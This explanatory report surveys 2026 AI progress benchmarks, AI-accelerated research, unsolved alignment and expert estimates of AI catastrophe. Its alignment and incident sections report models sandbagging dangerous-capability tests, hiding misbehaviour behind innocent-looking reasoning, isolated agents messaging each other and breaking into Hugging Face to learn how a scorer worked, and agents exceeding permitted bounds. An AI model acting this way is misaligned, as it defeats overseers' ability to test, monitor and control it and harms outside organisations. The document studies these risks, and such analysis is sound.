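One of the steepest rises was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which passes information between the model and the game. It scored 99.9% on the same day with different software, which used features that OpenAI had designed to help the model keep track of its work. The first figure is fairer for comparing companies. The gap between the two shows that a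 score depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, so a jump on one test has less effect on the overall score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent trend at about 14 points a year. By this measure, the best public models have improved quickly but steadily, without the sudden leap that the ARC-AGI-3 scores might suggest.

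METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, uses a measure that is easier to picture. It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and asks how long a task they can complete half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
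| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The length is the time a human expert needs, which may be very different from the time the AI takes. METR times the experts, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the experts' times. In a simple form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

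Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is how long the task takes an expert, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR warns people not to read too much into the latest figures. Lee reports that the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every seven months, it would take more than two years to get from the bottom of that range to the top. The best models now solve nearly all of METR's tasks, which makes their limits hard to measure. In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier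 AI Models* cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The estimates may also be biased, because nobody knows exactly how long each task takes a person. In March METR (2026) said that one way of correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%. Even a 60% reduction equals about nine months of progress at the seven-month doubling rate. Errors of this size make it unwise to compare two new models with similar horizons, but they are much too small to explain a rise from 4 minutes to many hours.

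### What the sceptics dispute

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, wrote about METR's chart in May 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached about 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls Mythos "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors" but objects to what people conclude from the chart. He argues that the chart covers software tasks, so it doesn't show that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, and that a system that fails half the time isn't reliable.

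The formula shows how much the second objection matters. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and b is 1. An employer who needs it to succeed 80% of the time can give it only tasks that take a person up to 4 hours. For a 95% success rate, the limit is about 50 minutes, and for 99%, about 10 minutes. Someone could therefore describe the same model as able to do two days' work or ten minutes' work, depending on the success rate they require.

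But if h doubles and the curve keeps its shape, all of these limits double too. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against claims about what AI can do today, but weaker against claims about how fast it is improving. Witkin is a harsher critic. In *Against the METR graph*, he thinks the chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers, but he accepts that METR's results for 80% success have improved at a similar rate.

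Witkin's better argument is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR admits. A computer scores them, few penalize mistakes, and none involves working with others. Lee adds that in a real workplace it can be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well. The results also depend heavily on the kind of task. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models see poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

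Kapoor and Narayanan make the general version of this argument in the joint text. They think existing benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability people take them to measure. A model could fix every bug in a benchmark and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller.

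In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply. He says the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

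This is more relevant to ordinary jobs than any benchmark, though it covers only a few months at two companies. It could also understate progress if employees gave the AI messier work as it improved. Even Naam calls the capabilities impressive, but he, Marcus and Witkin reject the claim that rising scores show AI will soon be able to do most people's jobs. On present evidence, they are right that the scores alone can't show this.

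### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI systems speed up AI research, that research could produce better systems, which could speed it up further. People call this recursive self-improvement, and much of the disagreement between the two teams is about how far it can go.

The pace of AI progress depends on whether AI speeds up research once or repeatedly. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research only once. Each year would then bring two years' worth of progress, which is fast but predictable. Now suppose the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, research would pass any given speed within two years. Something would run out first, such as computing power or real-world data, and Kapoor and Narayanan think such limits would slow progress early. *AI 2027* forecasts an explosion in capabilities before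 they do.

The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure.

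Others can't easily check this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, which is the same weakness Marcus and Witkin complain about. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees guessed that AI made them up to 12 times faster. A programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

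The faster pace is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that nothing had changed after a single jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. This may be why Epoch's index shows steady progress among public models while METR finds a doubling at one company.

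An earlier METR experiment had less dramatic results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made dozens of improvements. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that human contributors need about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, which costs roughly $2,500 at its assumed wage.

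The two results are compatible, because AI can speed up researchers a great deal before it can replace them. The models in the experiment worked alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. Anthropic's newest models are also probably better than the ones in the experiment.

METR's findings cast some doubt on a view both teams held in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, but "not dramatically so", because the remaining parts would hold it back. Ajeya Cotra of METR now says that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". "Dramatic" may not mean the same thing in both texts. But if the doubling is real, both teams may have been wrong about the speedup, despite their opposite views of the future.

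Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR is more careful. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in that conclusion. A doubling shows that the first step of the process can happen, but not that each step will lead to a bigger one.

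### Why alignment counts as unsolved

Experts who disagree about almost everything else can accept that no known method gives strong assurance that AI systems more capable than people will do what their developers intend. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers also can't give robust, quantifiable assurances that today's systems won't behave harmfully.

The difficulty starts with training, because developers can't write down everything they want. Instead, they train a model on something they can measure, such as how highly people rate its answers. In one experiment described in the report, this kind of feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. This problem is likely to get worse as AI takes on questions whose answers people can't check.

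A model can also learn the wrong goal when the feedback it gets is correct. Researchers trained an AI agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers couldn't tell which the agent had learned to do until they moved the coin.

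Even extensive testing may not solve this. If a company runs 1,000 tests of an AI agent and sees no harmful behaviour, it can be about 95% confident that the agent misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if customers then give the agent a million tasks, it could still misbehave nearly 3,000 times. The estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in use as it did in the tests.

The report gives reasons to doubt that assumption. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Developers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and this often reveals problems. But if developers train a model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning, it can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave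 anyway. Methods for examining what happens inside a model aren't yet reliable either.

Bengio and colleagues write that current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of human control, and that experts disagree about how likely this is in the future. They say it would take three things: an AI system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Alignment concerns the tendency. Someone can therefore agree that alignment is unsolved but worry much less about a loss of control, because they think that AI will never become capable enough or that companies can deny it the opportunity.

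### The failures of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 made the problem less theoretical. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files during the July security test, when they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, the main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring software worked. The agents' instructions didn't call for attacking another company, but training that rewards high scores can also reward attempts to learn how the scorer works.

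Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which three of its models broke into three real organisations during incorrectly set up security tests. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

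These incidents happened during tests, some of which asked the models to act as hackers, and people's mistakes contributed to some of them, so it would be a mistake to treat them as rehearsals for a takeover. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is mildly encouraging, because OpenAI found the problem before the public got the model. But two of the leading companies couldn't make their agents reliably stay within bounds, despite having strong commercial reasons to do so. That is strong evidence that alignment is unsolved for current systems, but weaker evidence about how hard it will be to solve for future ones.

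### Will present methods be enough?

Researchers have made progress on safety. Bengio and colleagues say AI systems are generally becoming more reliable and secure, and that attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers succeed less often, though still fairly often. Removing dangerous material from the training data also shows promise. In a foreword to the report, Bengio says working on it left him hopeful. But in a press release that AAP carried, he pointed to the gap between the pace of AI progress and the ability to put effective safeguards in place.

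Since no single safeguard is reliable, companies combine several. For example, they train a model to refuse harmful requests, then filter users' requests and the model's answers. If each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all of them. But if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. Adding safeguards helps much less when they share a weakness, just as consulting more experts helps less when they copy each other. An AI system smarter than the people who built its safeguards might be good at finding such a weakness.

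Even AI safety researchers disagreed a few years ago about how serious this is and what to do about it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, is based on interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI system seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or a collapse of trust in institutions.

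They also disagreed about the technology. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly an improved version of the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Six were enthusiastic about it and two had doubts.

These numbers are rough. Not everyone discussed every topic, so the eight people outside the seven and the two weren't necessarily undecided about a takeover. The interviewer deliberately looked for a variety of opinions, which would exaggerate the disagreement. But everyone in the group already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic, was available. A wider group would probably have disagreed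 even more about whether AI could seize control.

Two of the interviews show what the disagreement was about. Alex Turner argued that a user can ask a language model for a short program in a few words, without listing everything it shouldn't do, and usually get what she had in mind. People had once feared, he said, that AI would instead be like a literal-minded genie, which grants a wish in a way its owner never wanted. He thought that if AI ever took over, it would be because a person had told it to.

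Evan Hubinger was more worried about deception. A model might behave well because it has the right goals or because it is hiding the wrong ones, and its behaviour alone may not show which. He thought researchers would have to look inside the model to rule out deception, and found it hard to imagine succeeding without interpretability, "unless we just get lucky".

Turner's argument has held up well for everyday requests. Understanding what people want is a large part of doing it, and AI systems are much better at this than many researchers had feared. The failures of 2026 fit his argument less well, because a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. They don't prove Hubinger right either, because he worries about systems capable enough to hide this behaviour, and OpenAI and Anthropic noticed it without having to examine their models' internal workings.

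The joint text narrows the question further. Both teams think that companies should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Kapoor and Narayanan think that these limits and other controls can provide much of the protection needed even if nobody solves alignment. The *AI 2027* team agrees about weaker systems, but expects the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

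Nobody can test that yet, because the systems they disagree about don't exist. Bengio and colleagues say only that it remains unclear whether existing research on misalignment will be enough as AI becomes more capable.

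## How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is, and why do they differ?

Most AI researchers think that AI could end in disaster but probably won't. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, they gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of about 18%, to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

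The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A small shift in opinion could have caused this doubling, because people tend to answer in round numbers and only just over half of the 2024 respondents said 10% or more. The mean rose much less, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023 to 18.3%.

About 78% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to about 121%, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think that a 1% chance of catastrophe deserves attention and that 10% is an exaggeration.

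The concern also predates the alarm of September 2026. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI scientists signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. The statement gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both have signed it.

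Superforecasters, who have the best prediction records, worry less about an AI catastrophe than AI experts do. In spring 2026, their median estimate of the chance that AI will kill at least 10% of humanity by 2030 was 0.1%, according to Insider.gr. The article cites Molly Kinder, who studies AI and jobs, as saying that people regularly go to great lengths to avoid dangers that are much less likely and much less harmful.

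### Why some experts think the risk is tiny

Yann LeCun puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe below 1%. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have argued that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. They say humans and other social animals evolved that desire, and engineers have no need to build it into machines. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jensen Huang objects that the alarming percentages aren't scientific.

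LeCun's argument works well against the film scenario in which machines want power for its own sake, but less well against what safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. An AI system that manages a warehouse and one that looks for new drugs would both get more done with more computing power, and neither could do its job if switched off. Either might therefore resist being switched off, even with no desire to dominate. Engineers may be able to prevent this, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it will not happen in systems more capable than people.

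Ng's comparison was more persuasive in 2015 than it is now, when AI companies have had to pause some of their training because agents didn't stay within their limits. It is still somewhat persuasive as a reply to people who treat a distant possibility as a present emergency.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can increase until a machine knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if models keep improving in this way, some later model will be more intelligent than people.

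They could both be right. Waiting for cells to grow in a dish would slow down even an AI system better than every biologist, but human biologists have to wait too. Alexander's reply shows that AI could overtake people, but not how much power it would gain by doing so.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that AI would gain as much power as people fear. The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises his views on several scenarios. In one thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into them. Walsh thinks this confuses intelligence with power, because even a brilliant system would need planning permission and face lawsuits and public anger. He doubts that an engineered virus would kill everyone, because viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly. He says a nuclear war could kill about half of humanity, mostly through famine. The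 scenario he considers most likely is that AI helps people wreck their own societies through mass unemployment, misinformation and political hatred.

These are good reasons to think extinction would be hard to cause. They are much less reassuring about catastrophe, since a war that killed half of humanity would be far worse than any in history. His point about naturally evolved viruses may not apply to one that somebody designs to be both contagious and deadly.

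Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says AI systems wouldn't decide on their own to take over the internet, because people are in charge and AI is a tool (Newsbeast reports his comments from a *Guardian* article). The July break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence against this, because nobody had told the AI agents to attack another company.

### How far apart the estimates are

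A quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less. The 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, who work on this danger because it worries them, gave a median answer of 25%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of them said 70% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an even higher median, between 40% and 60%, for the audience at a Harvard event about the risk, surveyed before it began, although their question was worded slightly differently.

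The table compares the medians from these surveys with two sets of forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected.

| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | None | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
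| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2.4% |

Experts' estimates differ partly because the questions cover different outcomes and experts interpret them differently. If AI systems ran the world and kept humans as comfortable pets, that would be a permanent loss of power but not extinction. One safety leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control. Another didn't count a future as a loss of power if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

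Individual experts' figures are even harder to compare. People in the industry call their estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several estimates from September. Evan Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming that governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. His overall estimate might be much lower if he expects regulation, so the 70% doesn't necessarily make him more pessimistic than Irving.

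### What counts as a catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, seems to give the most alarming result. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people. Even if organisations took practical precautions, the experts expected five of the risks to stay above 10%.

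But the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses. It also counted some harms that are hard to measure, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* shows that this top category ranged from $100 billion in losses to a threat to humanity's existence. A series of cyberattacks that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify, so we can't infer the chance of extinction from a 20% chance of catastrophe in this sense.

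The 24 figures can't be added together either, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. According to the study, the figures summarise what experts believe, and small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold in spring 2026, asking about the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the people alive, or over 800 million, within five years. It also asked about the chance in a world where AI had become only a capable assistant by 2030, and in one where it could match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table combines the unconditional estimates from Insider.gr with those in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. All are the median AI expert's estimates.

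| Deadline | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. When no pace is assumed, the experts' median is about twice the superforecasters'. The assumed pace of progress therefore affects the estimate more than which group is asked.

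The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. Their lower estimates for a global catastrophe therefore reflect greater doubt that things would get that much worse, not simply a general optimism about AI. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to act as warnings and push governments to protect people before a global catastrophe could happen.

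### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The best-known attempt to settle the disagreement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and a group of experts on various threats to humanity estimated the risks, explained their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The institute paid participants for persuading others.

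It hardly worked for AI, where the experts ended with a median of 3% for human extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters with 0.38%. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The experts therefore differed more from each other than their median differed from the superforecasters'. About half of the experts also dropped out of the tournament, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical.

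80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the experts and superforecasters both put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at around 90%. If AI can't cause extinction without becoming powerful, dividing each group's extinction estimate by 0.9 gives a rough chance of extinction once powerful AI exists, which is 3.3% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters. So nearly all of the gap between their extinction estimates comes from what they thought would happen after powerful AI arrives.

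The gap looks smaller in the institute's more recent results. In 2022 the AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2.1%. By 2026 the figures were 5% and 2.4%. The institute asked a different group of experts the second time, so the drop doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though the disaster had several fewer years in which to happen.

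### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group. It recruited 11 people who thought the risk was very low (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who thought it was high. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and paid for the study, had recommended some of the concerned experts. Others came through the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

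Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned expert spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

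| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts | 25% | 20% |

The concerned experts changed their estimates slightly, and much of that change was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

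The institute found moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other, as each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The institute then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. It wanted ones that people could settle by 2030. For example, suppose a participant who puts the risk at 25% thinks a certain event is 20% likely. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by how likely each result is, has to equal her present estimate:

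0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

She can't know in advance which way she will move, but the event would teach her something either way.

One of the best cruxes was whether ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, would find that AI systems could act autonomously in dangerous ways, such as by avoiding attempts to shut them down. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned expert from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. People may also disagree in 2030 about the answer, because it isn't obvious what a system must do to count. One that buys space for copies of itself on several cloud services is hard to switch off, but one that breaks into secure computing centres is far more dangerous.

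Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. They may have wanted to fit in, but it is also sensible to expect that a careful colleague who changes her mind has learned something.

The two groups disagreed mainly about the longer term. They differed on how long AI would take to become far more capable than people in every important field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for such systems, and how well society would respond to the danger.

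Experts who disagree modestly on several such questions can disagree enormously about how likely extinction is. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) sets out four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI did become that powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable the systems whose goals would lead them to do so.

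Suppose one person thinks that each of these has a 70% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed. Her estimate of the chance of doom is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. If another person says 30% for each, his estimate is about 0.8%. Both think every question is quite uncertain, but her estimate is about 30 times his.

The participants also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned experts started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Both attitudes have been right in the past. Most predictions of doom have failed, but mammoths died out after encountering humans, a species new to them.

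The two groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned experts 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a fall of more than half in the human population, or very low human well-being. So the sceptics weren't certain that AI would turn out well, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The institute changed the period and the range of harms at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the agreement.

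People do sometimes change their minds outside such studies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, long believed that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

### Tools and agents

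Field found a similar division among AI experts, whose answers formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that the risks are overstated. Experts in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. These clusters describe tendencies, and not every expert fits neatly into one.

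The experts who saw AI as a tool also tended to know less about AI safety. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results, 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard the name. Experts who were more familiar with the idea were less likely to think that the risks were overstated.

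Field suggests that some experts may doubt the danger because they don't know the research. This is a reasonable guess, but the correlation between familiarity and people's answers was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, with worry about AI leading people to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where they would have been both worried and familiar with the research.

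Some experts may also understand instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half of the experts agreed with its best-known example, that advanced AI systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves.

Field's experiment gives another reason to doubt that low concern comes mainly from ignorance. He asked the experts to read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and then asked for their opinions again. The warnings made no clear difference. A short passage is a weak test, but one might expect the warnings to have had more effect if ignorance were the main cause.

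The argument from ignorance can also be used against the most concerned experts. They knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others, so a sceptic could say that they worry because they don't understand the technology. Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. He says that most people inside AI companies who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine it would begin. Marcus doesn't dismiss the danger, however. He thinks Jacob Coxon exaggerates what AI will soon do, but finds Coxon's account of the companies plausible and disturbing.

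### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound basis for any of these figures. They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

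A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events. Car insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither shows whether people could keep control of a machine smarter than themselves.

A forecaster could also use a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use physics to estimate from these how often a very large one should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, they found speculation that anyone could have come up with. One idea was that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

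The remaining option is to rely on the forecaster's track record, but the essay argues that even an excellent record wouldn't help. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives an answer below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities of the events they forecast were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the first to reliably score better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

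Heidy Khlaaf, who objects that nobody can currently test such claims, also says there are too few concrete examples of how a superintelligent system would cause a catastrophe, according to Newsbeast. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless". But she thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth, which implies that she has some basis for comparing the predictions.

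The argument about track records is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the mix of questions. Someone who suspected the second forecaster of exaggerating small risks could ask about a thousand unrelated events that each had a 0.1% chance of happening. The forecaster would say 1% for each, implying that about ten would happen, but only about one would, which would reveal the exaggeration. It would still be impossible to check whether someone good at forecasting ordinary rare events is also good at forecasting human extinction.

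Forecasters can also do well on events that have no close precedent. In December 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate reached 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", and the invasion began on 24 February. But this is only modest support for estimates of extinction risk, because countries have invaded their neighbours many times and the forecasters could follow the build-up in the news.

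It may be better to forecast smaller disasters too. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused harms of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, which might help them estimate the risk of larger ones, much as small asteroid impacts help them estimate the risk of large impacts. The analogy could fail because a large asteroid does what a small one does with more energy, but an AI system that escaped human control might do things that no earlier accident had involved.

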